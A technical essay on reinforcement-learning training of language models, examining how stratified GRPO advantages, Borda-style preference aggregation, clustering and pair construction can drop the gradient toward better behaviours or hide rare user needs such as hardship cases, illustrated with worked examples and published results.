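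Their argument starts from a simple identity. Let $R_i$ be the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar R$ the average over the whole rollout group and $\bar R_k$ the average over its stratum $k$. Then

$$R_i - \bar R = (R_i - \bar R_k) + (\bar R_k - \bar R).$$

The left side is the pooled advantage, before any division by a standard deviation. The first term on the right is the stratified advantage. The second term, which Zhu and colleagues call cross-stratum bias, is the same for every attempt in a stratum. They prove that removing it lowers the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance between the stratum averages. Their method also divides each stratified advantage by the stratum's standard deviation.

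They then work out which direction this pushes the model on average. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an attempt falls in stratum $k$, $\mu_k$ the expected reward there, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of that reward, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change produced by a small change in the model. Their Theorem 3 states that the expected update is

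$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}\, \nabla \mu_k.$$

But the model's expected reward is $J = \sum_k p_k \mu_k$, and by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_k p_k \nabla \mu_k + \sum_k \mu_k \nabla p_k.$$

The first part improves the model's attempts within each stratum. The second part, which is absent from Theorem 3, moves the model towards strata with higher rewards. Pure within-stratum scoring can make an agent better at answering both with no searches and with two, but it never rewards switching from none to two.

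The term disappears in the proof because advantages within a stratum average zero. Any factor that multiplies them all equally therefore drops out, including the change in the stratum's probability. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the step where "the structural part of the gradient is eliminated" and present it as a merit.

Because the probabilities add up to one, their changes add up to zero, and the missing term can also be written as $\sum_k (\mu_k - J)\nabla p_k$. The factor $\mu_k - J$ is the long-run version of the offset that the paper calls a bias. Ordinary GRPO uses that offset to learn that one behaviour works better than another. The paper also proves that stratified advantages are "globally unbiased", meaning that they average zero over all attempts, but this doesn't guarantee that the update points towards higher expected reward.

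When the model can't influence a feature, such as a user's need, $\nabla p_k$ is zero and so is the missing term. This lack of influence is the proviso in Pearl's theorem. Grouping on such a feature leaves out nothing that training could have used, but dividing by $\sigma_k$ still changes each stratum's weight.

In this example, one question has eight attempts. Four attempts used no searches and scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. The other four used two searches and scored 1, 1, 1 and 0. The table gives each attempt's advantage after division by the standard deviation. The last column blends 60% stratified and 40% pooled advantage, as Zhu and colleagues did for one of their models.

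| Attempt | Number of attempts | Pooled (GRPO) | Stratified | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, right | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| No search, wrong | 3 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.75 |
| Two searches, right | 3 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Two searches, wrong | 1 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.44 |
| Total for the searching attempts | 4 | +2.00 | 0 | +0.80 |

Attempts that searched succeeded three times as often as those that didn't. The pooled advantages for the four searching attempts add up to +2, so GRPO makes searching more likely. Their stratified advantages add up to zero. The single right answer without a search gets three times the credit of a right answer found by searching, because it is compared with a lower group average. If these rates held, an agent that always searched would be right 75% of the time instead of 50%, but stratified scoring alone would not train the agent to search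 more.

Zhu and colleagues have a serious counterargument based on exploration. Early in training, an agent may use search results badly. If its attempts without a search score 1, 1, 0, 0 and its attempts with two searches score 1, 0, 0, 0, pooled scoring discourages searching, which is correct given the agent's present skill. But the agent may then never practise searching enough to learn that it could work better. Stratified scoring removes this pressure and still rewards the one successful attempt that used search.

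Their training curves fit that account. With GRPO, the base model settled at about one search per question, while the blended method reached about 2.5. The curves don't include pure stratification, so they can't show whether it would have raised the number of searches on its own.

The experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and sampled eight attempts per question. An attempt earned a reward only if its answer matched the reference exactly. The table averages the published scores separately over three benchmarks that need one fact per question and four that need several.

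| Model and scoring | One fact | Several facts | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, GRPO | 50.1 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| Base, stratified | 48.0 | 28.2 | 36.7 |
| Base, blended | 50.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| Instruct, GRPO | 41.0 | 20.3 | 29.2 |
| Instruct, stratified | 48.9 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| Instruct, blended | 49.9 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

Stratification clearly helped in these tests, even without the missing term. On the base model, it lowered scores by about 2 points where one fact was enough and raised them by more than 7 where several were needed. The instruct model's large gain is harder to interpret, because GRPO training collapsed on that model and the comparison is with a failed run.

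Blending added 4.9 points on the base model, about half of them from one benchmark, Bamboogle. It added only 0.6 on the instruct model, where the pooled share was 20%. Zhu and colleagues introduced the blend because small strata give noisy averages. Dividing eight attempts among strata leaves some with only one, and a lone attempt always has an advantage of zero.

But the blend also restores part of the missing push towards better strata (40% of it in the worked example), so either explanation could account for the gain. Much larger rollout groups could distinguish the two, because 64 attempts per question would reduce the noise without restoring the missing push.

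Each search takes time and may cost money, which can be a good reason not to reward searching. Subtracting a penalty for each search from the reward is more transparent than including the number of searches in the grouping key, because it gives users and designers a figure to debate. In the worked example, two searches raise the average reward from 0.25 to 0.75, so a penalty of 0.25 per search would make the average rewards of the two behaviours equal.

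Whether a variable belongs in the grouping key also depends on which step is being judged. The number of searches an agent has run is fixed before its next step, so it can be part of the key for judging that step. But the number is a result of the earlier steps, so a comparison that holds it constant leaves out their effect on it.

### Rankings of three or more responses

Haunsperger and Saari (1991), in *The Lack of Consistency for Statistical Decision Procedures*, prove that when two replies are compared by success rate, a ranking that holds in every stratum also holds in the pooled data if every stratum divides its cases between the replies in the same ratio. No looser rule about the ratios guarantees this. In Log 1, the ratio of A to B is nine to one among routine cases and one to nine among hardship cases, so pooling can reverse the ranking. Log 2 has the same ratio in both groups, so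 this kind of reversal can't occur there.

Ignoring small differences gives little protection against reversals. Haunsperger and Saari show that a designer who can't control the ratios would have to treat any gap of up to a third as a tie to guarantee that pooling never reverses an agreed ranking. A's false lead in Log 1 is 31 points, just below that threshold.

Equal assignment isn't enough to prevent a reversal when a method uses ranks. Haunsperger and Saari apply the Kruskal-Wallis test to two data sets, each with two readings from each of three machines. The test sorts all the measurements, replaces each with its position (1 for the lowest) and adds up the positions for each machine.

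| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data set | 5.89, 5.98 | 5.81, 5.90 | 5.80, 5.99 |
| Rank total | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Second data set | 5.69, 5.74 | 5.63, 5.71 | 5.62, 6.00 |
| Rank total | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank total, pooled | 26 | 22 | 30 |

Machine 1 comes first in both data sets, but Machine 3 comes first when they are pooled.

Counting pairs shows how this happens. Apart from a constant, a machine's rank total is the number of pairs in which its reading beats another machine's. A pipeline counts the same thing when it pairs each response with every lower-scoring one. Within the two data sets, Machine 1 wins 10 such pairs, Machine 3 wins 8 and Machine 2 wins 6. Pooling adds 24 pairs between the sets, of which Machine 3 wins 12 and the others win 6 each. This is because Machine 3's reading of 6.00 in the second set beats everything in the first, and no other reading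 in the second set beats anything in the first.

Every machine had the same number of readings in each set, so the pooled order isn't a mistake. Machine 3 has the highest average reading, 5.85 against 5.83 for Machine 1. Ranking within the second data set reduced Machine 3's big lead to a single place. If the machines were replies and the readings were benefits to users, choosing between the two orders would mean deciding whether one large benefit outweighs several small ones.

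Haunsperger and Saari (1991) call a procedure weakly consistent if, whenever two data sets lead to the same decision, the combined data lead to it too. They conclude that many procedures, possibly most, are not weakly consistent. Saari's *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability* traces Simpson's paradox and several voting paradoxes to the same geometric argument. The foreword to the 1991 paper reports a real case in which life expectancy in the Soviet Union as a whole, calculated in the usual way, was lower than in any single republic, a result its discoverers first took for an arithmetical error.

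A related mismatch can arise between training and evaluation. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, studied models trained on an average of scores for single examples but judged by a measure computed over the whole data set. Accuracy is the same either way, but the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a model finds the positive cases, becomes a measure of accuracy when it is averaged example by example. This matters for rare needs, because a classifier that never detected hardship in Log 1 would be 80% accurate but have a Dice coefficient of zero over the whole log.

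Nagaraja and Sanders (2020), in *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests*, prove that the sign test for matched pairs, which counts how often each side wins, is consistent, meaning that when several data sets favour the same side, the combined data favour it more strongly. A pipeline that compares two replies can use this by forming pairs only within strata and then adding up the wins. In Log 1, B wins most of the pairs in both strata, so it also wins most of the total. The pairs reuse the same cases many times, so their number overstates the evidence, but this doesn't change which side wins. The guarantee applies only when the strata agree, and in Log 2 they don't, because A does better for routine needs and B for hardship.

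## How fine the strata are and what happens to rare needs

In Log 2, Reply A resolved 92% of routine cases and Reply B resolved 88%. Among hardship cases, A resolved 20% and B resolved 60%. A pipeline that leaves need out of its grouping key puts all 1,000 people in one stratum and must favour one reply for all of them, so it requires a rule for weighing their interests against each other.

Choosing by the number of people better served favours A, because nine in ten have a routine need and A is more likely to resolve it. The average outcome favours B, which resolved 426 of its 500 cases (85.2%) against A's 424 (84.8%). The two rules disagree because A's resolution rate is only 4 points higher for routine cases, while B's is 40 points higher for hardship cases, and counting people ignores the size of these gaps.

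Let $h$ be the share of people in hardship. B has the better average outcome when

$$40h > 4(1-h), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%.$$

A majority label favours A until $h$ reaches one half, so the two rules pick different replies when $h$ is between 9.1% and 50%. In Log 2, $h$ is 10%, just inside that range, so following the majority resolves almost as many cases on average as the other rule. With 30% in hardship, it would resolve 9 fewer cases in every 100. A maximin rule, which ranks replies only by how well they serve the worst-served need, would pick B at any share above zero.

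Pipelines often end up with one of these rules without anyone choosing it. If each person compares the two replies and picks the one that suits their need, the data contain 900 labels for A and 100 for B, and A's Bradley-Terry score is 2.2 points higher. If the pipeline instead pairs every resolved case with every unresolved case that got the other reply, it forms 32,376 pairs favoring B and 31,376 favoring A, and B scores slightly higher. The people and their needs are the same under both methods, but the first collects opinions and the second collects outcomes.

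B's lead of 0.4 points among all 1,000 people in the single stratum is also far too small to trust, since its standard error is 2.3 points. B's 40-point lead among the 100 hardship cases has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Leaving need out of the grouping hides this clear difference.

### Splitting helps only if the need is visible

With two strata, the pipeline can learn to send A to people with routine needs and B to people in hardship. That would resolve 88.8% of cases, more than either reply alone, and neither group would do worse than under its better single reply. But the assistant has to know which person it is answering. Suppose it sends B to a fraction $s$ of the people in hardship and to a fraction $f$ of the others. The percentage of resolved cases is then

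$$84.8 + 4s - 3.6f.$$

An assistant that recognizes half of the hardship cases and misreads one routine case in ten resolves 86.4%, so even poor recognition beats sending everyone the same reply. If the messages contain no clue, $s$ and $f$ are equal and the assistant does best by sending B to everyone, which resolves 85.2%.

The result can be worse when the need is in the grouping key but not in the prompt. Pairs formed within each need favour A by 22,556 to 15,456, because the routine stratum has nine times as many people and can form 81 times as many comparisons. The single stratum narrowly favoured B. So a designer who adds the need to the key to protect people in hardship, but forgets to show it to the model, moves the assistant away from the reply that helps them. Standardized weights, which count each stratum by its share of the population, reduce the imbalance but don't give the model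 the missing information.

### Training on needs that the model can't see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove which ranking a reward model learns when there is hidden context, assuming unlimited comparisons, with every pair of alternatives compared equally often, and a model that can give each alternative any score.

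Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, counting everyone together. The average of these shares over all $n$ alternatives is called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b).$$

The learned scores rank the alternatives in exactly this order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts the score $r_a$ until the model's predicted win rate for $a$, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual one:

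$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = BC(a).$$

The left side rises with $r_a$, so an alternative with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

With only two replies, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students lose advice they rely on to work out how to pay for college.

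Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students are well off and that each of them loses 1 unit of usefulness when the grant information is shown, while each of the other students gains 20. Showing it then gains 3.2 units per student on average, but it wins only 20% of the comparisons. It would still win only 20% if the poorer students gained 2,000 units each, because the comparisons record which option each student prefers but not how much it matters to them.

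The Borda count replaces each person's benefit with a rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an alternative's Borda count equals its average percentile across people, when each person's alternatives are ranked by how useful they are to that person. Moving from someone's worst option to their best therefore counts the same whether it improves the layout of an answer or gets them into college. They add that ignoring the size of the benefit isn't always bad, since a rule that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a small group with intense preferences dictate to everyone else.

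Using outcome data solves only part of this problem. In Log 2, each resolved case counts once, whether it spared someone a late fee or kept their electricity on, so even the average outcome leaves out most of what is at stake for each person.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average usefulness in some cases, such as when the hidden context changes each alternative's usefulness by a random amount drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution, as simple carelessness might. Differences in need don't fit this condition, since going from a routine need to hardship lowers A's success rate by 72 points and B's by only 28.

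A better algorithm can't recover average usefulness from comparisons alone either, because a population that doesn't care which of two replies it gets and one split evenly between strong opposite preferences both produce 50% for each reply. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss can be. In their model, usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and people choose with some randomness. If people pick a perfect answer over a useless one 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, then for every training method there is some population where the best achievable average is about 2.5 times what the method delivers. This is a worst case, and the loss from a typical log may be far smaller.

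With more than two replies, a compromise can also lose. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three queries, in which strategy A is best on two, strategy B is best on the third, and strategy C always comes second. If C scores 0.9 on each of A's queries and 0.5 on the query where A scores nothing, its total is 2.3, against 2 for A and 1 for B. But the Borda points are 4 for A, 3 for C and 2 for B, so training favours A. Borda points depend only on rank, so an answer gets no extra credit for serving the common need almost perfectly and the rare one fairly well.

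The ranking also depends on which answers the pipeline samples. Suppose the candidates in the overdue-bill example include nine variants of Reply B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still beats B and each variant 90% of the time. B beats A only 10% of the time but always beats the variants, so its average win rate is 91%. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either reply. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to crowded answers. It needs a measure of when two answers are close, so the designer has to decide which responses count as the same, as well as which situations do.

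Real reward models add their own errors because they score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. Training chooses parameters that fit most comparisons, so the model can reverse a preference that few comparisons bear on.

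### Why automatic clusters miss rare needs

When the log doesn't record the need, a pipeline can try to find it by clustering the embeddings of people's messages. But embeddings mostly capture topic and wording, so two messages about electricity bills tend to look more alike than two messages from people who can't pay.

The usual clustering method, K-means, makes this worse for small groups. It places a fixed number of centres so that the total squared distance from each case to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Dividing $n$ cases into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ whose centres are a distance $d$ apart reduces that total by

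$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}\, d^2.$$

Suppose half of the 1,000 cases in Log 2 concern electricity and half concern phones, regardless of need. Separating the 100 hardship cases reduces the within-cluster sum of squares, which k-means minimizes, by $90d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the two needs. Separating the topics reduces it by $250D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the two topics. Splitting by topic therefore gives the better k-means result whenever $D$ is more than 60% of $d$. If only 10 people were in hardship, a topic difference one-fifth as large as the difference in need would be enough.

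Designers often choose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares each case's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is averaged over all cases, so small groups barely affect it. If giving 20 people their own cluster raised their scores from 0.1 to 0.9, the average over 1,000 cases would rise by only 0.016. A drop of less than 0.02 in everyone else's scores would cancel that gain.

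Minimum stratum sizes remove any small clusters that remain. Tiny strata do give unreliable rankings, but the number of cases a ranking needs depends on how much the replies' results differ. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the hardship difference (20% against 60%) requires about 20 people per reply, while the same chance of detecting the routine difference (92% against 88%) requires about 880. A minimum of 100 cases per stratum would therefore keep a routine stratum of 100, which is too small to rank the replies reliably, and discard a stratum of 40 people in hardship that could have been large enough. Designers could instead set the minimum according to the expected difference, but they can't estimate that difference for a need nobody has noticed.

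Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, tested how fine such clusters should be. They grouped about 6,000 film viewers by age, gender and occupation and trained a model to guess which of four films each viewer watched next. Their method, P-GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the past rewards of the viewer's cluster. Accuracy rose as they added clusters, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was smallest at around 20. Performance fell when there were so many clusters that each had too few examples. Random clusters brought no gain, so the benefit depended on grouping viewers by meaningful traits.

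With 6,000 people in twenty clusters, the average cluster has 300 members, so a taste shared by 60 viewers would probably not get its own cluster, and the reported gap couldn't show how those viewers fared. The paper's comparison of methods shows that the gap is still worth reporting next to the average.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
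| Separate averages per cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| A learned hidden variable for each viewer's taste | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The learned hidden variable looks nearly as good as P-GRPO by accuracy alone, but it almost doubled the gap.

### An experiment with sixty simulated raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried the whole procedure, from clustering to separate reward models, on simulated raters whose true groups they knew. The 60 raters, in three groups of 20, made 971 comparisons. One group preferred short answers, one long answers, and one technical answers of medium length. A program then described each rater by the average embedding of the answers they preferred, plus a number for length, and sorted the raters into three clusters. Each cluster got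 its own reward model. The researchers call this method preference-aware RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The clusters matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.443 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The silhouette score was 0.199, which Gopinadh and colleagues attribute to the groups differing in style rather than meaning. Including response length among the inputs helped the matching, since length was the main difference between the groups. Someone looking for an unknown need wouldn't know which measure to include.

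Even these rough clusters improved the predictions.

| Raters | One shared reward model | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The experiment supports the claim that one reward model serves conflicting tastes badly. It can't support the paper's further claim that majorities crowd out minorities, because the three groups were the same size. The "majority" in the results is the group that the shared model happened to suit best.

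The shared model is also a weak baseline, as guessing would have been right half the time. The test set had only about 240 comparisons from 15 raters, so the 3-point shortfall could be due to chance, and the change in the gap is just as uncertain. Gopinadh and colleagues scored existing answers and never trained a language model on the rewards, so they did not test whether users would have received better answers.

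### Noise or need

A label that goes against most others may be a mistake, or it may come from someone with different needs. Two papers from 2025 treat such labels in nearly opposite ways.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, train image generators on pairs of pictures. They recognize both explanations. In one of their examples the label favoured the right-hand picture, and when they asked 25 people, 18 preferred the left one and 7 agreed with the label. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, nevertheless plays down both kinds of minority label. For each pair it computes a suspicion score $u$ by multiplying two numbers: how strongly recent versions of the model disagree with the label, and how much those versions differ among themselves. The pair's weight in training is then

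$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k u},$$

with $k = 10$ for the smaller of the two generators, so a pair with $u = 0.1$ counts half. A further term in the formula strengthens the lesson from pairs that look like majority labels.

The method works well by the paper's measures. After ordinary training, the smaller generator scored 0.16 on ImageReward, an automatic score that predicts which pictures people like. Flipping a random 20% of the labels lowered this to 0.00. Adaptive-DPO reached 0.34 with the same flips and 0.43 with the original labels. But random flips are noise by construction, and ImageReward favors images that match popular taste. These results therefore cannot show whether people like the seven who preferred the right-hand picture got better or worse images.

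The best argument for damping is that most labels that go against the majority can be mistakes. Suppose 2% of people have a rare need and everyone mislabels one pair in twenty. Then 1.9% of all labels are correct reports of the rare need and 4.9% are mistakes by everyone else, so 72% of the labels that go against the majority are wrong. If the model has no information about who is asking, even the correct ones don't help it serve those people separately and only lower its confidence in the answer that suits the other 98%.

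*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) models the minority separately. It uses 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the person seeking help rated the supporter from 1 to 5 at regular intervals. A person belonged to the minority if at most 60% of their ratings were 4 or 5, and this group made up 18.6% of conversations. The method starts with two copies of a model, assigns each person to the copy that assigns a higher probability to their conversations, trains each copy on the conversations of the people assigned to it, and repeats.

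With the strongest starting model, the macro F1 score for predicting minority users' satisfaction rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Macro F1 gives high and low satisfaction equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. The gain came from recognizing dissatisfaction, where F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.80. Predictions of high satisfaction in the minority got slightly worse, and F1 for low satisfaction in the majority fell from 0.21 to 0.08. Each copy had partly learned to guess its group's usual rating. These figures also come from the best training round on the validation data. When Fu and colleagues used the two copies to guide a single final predictor, that predictor beat ordinary reinforcement learning with two starting models but did slightly worse with the strongest one.

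Defining the minority by ratings is a deeper problem, because people give ratings after they see the response. The minority may therefore include people with unusual needs, people who had poor supporters, and people who rarely give high marks. The ratings do suggest a real difference between the groups. Minority users gave high marks to 44% of responses that addressed their feelings and 33% of those that offered questions or information, while majority users gave high marks to 94% and 91%. Both groups preferred the same kind of support, but the kind of support made more difference to the minority.

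The best argument for separate treatment is that damping can't be undone later. Once a pipeline has given the evidence of a need almost no weight, the finished model looks more consistent, so nobody has a reason to investigate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) adds that personalization can help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. In Log 2 this is true if the assistant recognizes every need correctly. When it misreads a routine case as hardship, that person's chance falls by 4 points, which seems a small loss given that a person loses 40 points from the opposite mistake.

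Further evidence can often distinguish noise from need, and the simplest way to get it is to ask people twice. Suppose 10% of labels go against the majority. If these are independent slips, about 10 people in 1,000 will go against the majority on both of two similar questions. If they come from a tenth of the population with a stable need, about 100 will. Halpern and colleagues report the stronger result that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the types of people in a population and their proportions. Gölz and colleagues point out that anonymous users cannot be clustered if each gives only one comparison.

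The equivalent test in a log of outcomes is whether the reversal recurs among new people who share the suspected need. Slips should also be spread fairly evenly, while reversals that reflect a need should cluster in particular requests or circumstances.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to decide where to look for missed needs. Their models predict a range of scores for each response, and the researchers use these ranges to estimate how much of the variation in preferences the visible text explains. The text explained 89% of the variation in data labelled for helpfulness alone and 77% in data labelled for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when they mixed the two sets without marking which was which. A low figure can mean that preferences depend on something missing from the text, but careless labelling would lower it too. The researchers therefore recommend reading the responses with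 the widest ranges. This is slow, but it is probably the only step here that could reveal a need nobody had thought of.

### Needs that the model always fails

A rare need can also vanish without any conflicting labels. GRPO learns nothing from a rollout group whose rewards are all equal. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the chance of such a silent group for $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$:

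$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Silent groups with 8 attempts | Silent groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 20% | 17% | almost none |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Suppose one prompt in ten comes from a person in hardship, and the assistant succeeds on 1% of attempts at those prompts and 60% of attempts at the rest. With eight attempts per prompt, hardship prompts make up only 0.9% of the groups that provide a training signal. They lose more than nine-tenths of their influence on training, although nobody decided to give them less weight.

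A prompt can go a long time without providing a training signal. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training run on 64,000 prompts, with eight attempts each time a prompt was used, in which many hard prompts went for long stretches without one correct attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups in which every attempt fails as the central case, since the model has no success to learn from. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also provide no signal, but there the model already does what is rewarded.

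*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) interprets the same fact favourably, as a natural curriculum in which training concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability and expands to harder ones as the model improves. This is reasonable for mathematics, where practice on medium problems helps with hard ones. It is less convincing for requests about hardship, because practice at giving payment instructions may never lead the model to a first useful answer for someone who can't pay.

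Groups with a single success still provide a training signal, though it is slightly too weak. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, among groups that aren't silent, correct answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average. If the true success rate is 5% and one attempt in eight succeeds, the group's average is 12.5%, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.95. This error is minor compared with the loss of signal from silent groups, which make up two-thirds of all groups at that success rate.

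More attempts help when success is rare but possible. At a 5% success rate, going from 8 to 64 attempts cuts the silent share, where every attempt fails, from 66% to 4%, but takes eight times the compute. Self-hinting adds hints to the prompt during training so that some attempts succeed, and leaves the reward unchanged. It can help the model learn to meet a need it always fails to meet, but only if someone knows enough about that need to supply the hint.

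P-GRPO's running averages help less than they seem to. If a cluster has succeeded 10% of the time and all eight new attempts fail, each attempt gets an advantage of −0.33, where ordinary GRPO would give zero. The model learns to avoid those answers but not what to do instead, and if the cluster has never succeeded, the advantage is still zero. When success rates are stable, P-GRPO's formula also gives the same average advantages as ordinary GRPO in Wang and colleagues' example, although they argue that their method gives hard and easy clusters a fairer share of the training signal. The three clusters in the example succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, and both methods give them average advantages (ignoring the sign) of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0.

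None of these remedies works when the scoring doesn't account for the need. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group of responses with identical rewards produces no reward-driven learning, even if every response is unsafe. The same happens when a model gives someone without money eight correct sets of payment instructions and the scorer checks only whether the instructions are correct. All eight get full marks, and sampling 64 such responses would still produce no difference in reward.

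## Turning outcomes into rankings and weighing the strata

When the responses in a stratum get different scores, most pipelines keep only their order. In Log 2, Reply A's success rate is 0.04 higher than B's among routine cases, while B's is 0.40 higher than A's among hardship cases. A pipeline that writes one preference pair per stratum records "A over B" for routine cases and "B over A" for hardship cases, and the resulting data don't show that the second gap is ten times as wide.

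The comparisons preserve some information about the size of each difference if the pipeline pairs every resolved case with every unresolved case that got the other reply. In the routine stratum, A wins 11% of all possible comparisons and loses 7%. In the hardship stratum, B wins 48% and loses 8%. The differences are again 4 and 40 percentage points. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each stratum scores the winner 0.45 higher in the first and 1.79 higher in the second, so the tenfold difference shrinks to a fourfold one.

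Halpern and colleagues report that prominent systems often reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote before training and treat disagreement as noise. A response that wins 51 to 49 then counts the same as one that wins 99 to 1. The reward model ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

### The same scores can make very different pairs

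Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, held the scores fixed and varied only which responses were paired. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Each way of pairing two of these seven positions gave one data set, for a total of 21 for each of four starting models.

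Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs of $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu - 2\sigma$ had a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. That was about 3 points better than the usual practice of pairing the best response with the worst. Pairs of $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.63%. The best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the model overfitted them.

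Xiao and colleagues measure the distance between the two responses in standard deviations of the scores for that prompt. The pair is therefore four standard deviations apart whether the prompt's answers are all about equally good or a bad answer would do real harm. This method makes training more efficient, but it also removes any sign of which prompts had more at stake.

How a pipeline combines two scores matters even more. In one experiment in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model to design feasible engines with the right mass. A critic scored each design on both requirements. The researchers built 4,000 pairs in several ways from the same pool of designs and trained the same model on each set with the same recipe. One rule, the hard gate, ranks designs by mass only after they pass a feasibility threshold. The other rules add the two scores,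 with different weights on feasibility.

| Rule for ranking designs | New designs that met both requirements | Pairs shared with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 31.1% | 100% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 1 | 13.4% | 10% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 0.1 | 31.2% | 15% |
| Sum, feasibility weight 0.005 | 25.8% | 21% |

With equal weights, the chosen and rejected designs differed a lot in feasibility and hardly at all in mass, so the model learned little about mass. Equal weights don't give two scores equal influence when one varies over a wider range. A weight of 0.005 worked best for picking a single design out of a pool, but it produced worse training pairs than 0.1. DPO trains only on the pairs, not on the scores used to build them, so a rule that works well for finding the best response can still be a poor way to choose the rejected one.

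The effect isn't universal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gate and the equal-weight sum led to nearly the same accuracy. On a later task, designing heart-signal software, a method for choosing the weight in advance also did much worse than the gate with two of three model families. But the engine result is hard to attribute to anything except the pairs, because nothing else changed.

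### Four ways to combine two needs

A gate gives one requirement priority over another, while a sum lets a surplus on one make up for a shortfall on the other. The same choice arises between groups of people when one reply has to serve both of the needs in Log 2.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.848 | 0.852 | B |
| Equal weight per need | 0.56 | 0.74 | B |
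| Worst-served need | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Each gap divided by its stratum's standard deviation | 0.120 | 0.082 | A |

The last row divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of a single outcome and weights the result by the share of people. Across both replies, 90% of routine cases ended in success, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.30$. For hardship cases, the rate was 40% and the standard deviation is 0.49. A's weighted advantage in routine cases is $0.9 \times 0.04/0.30 = 0.120$, and B's in hardship cases is $0.1 \times 0.40/0.49 = 0.082$.

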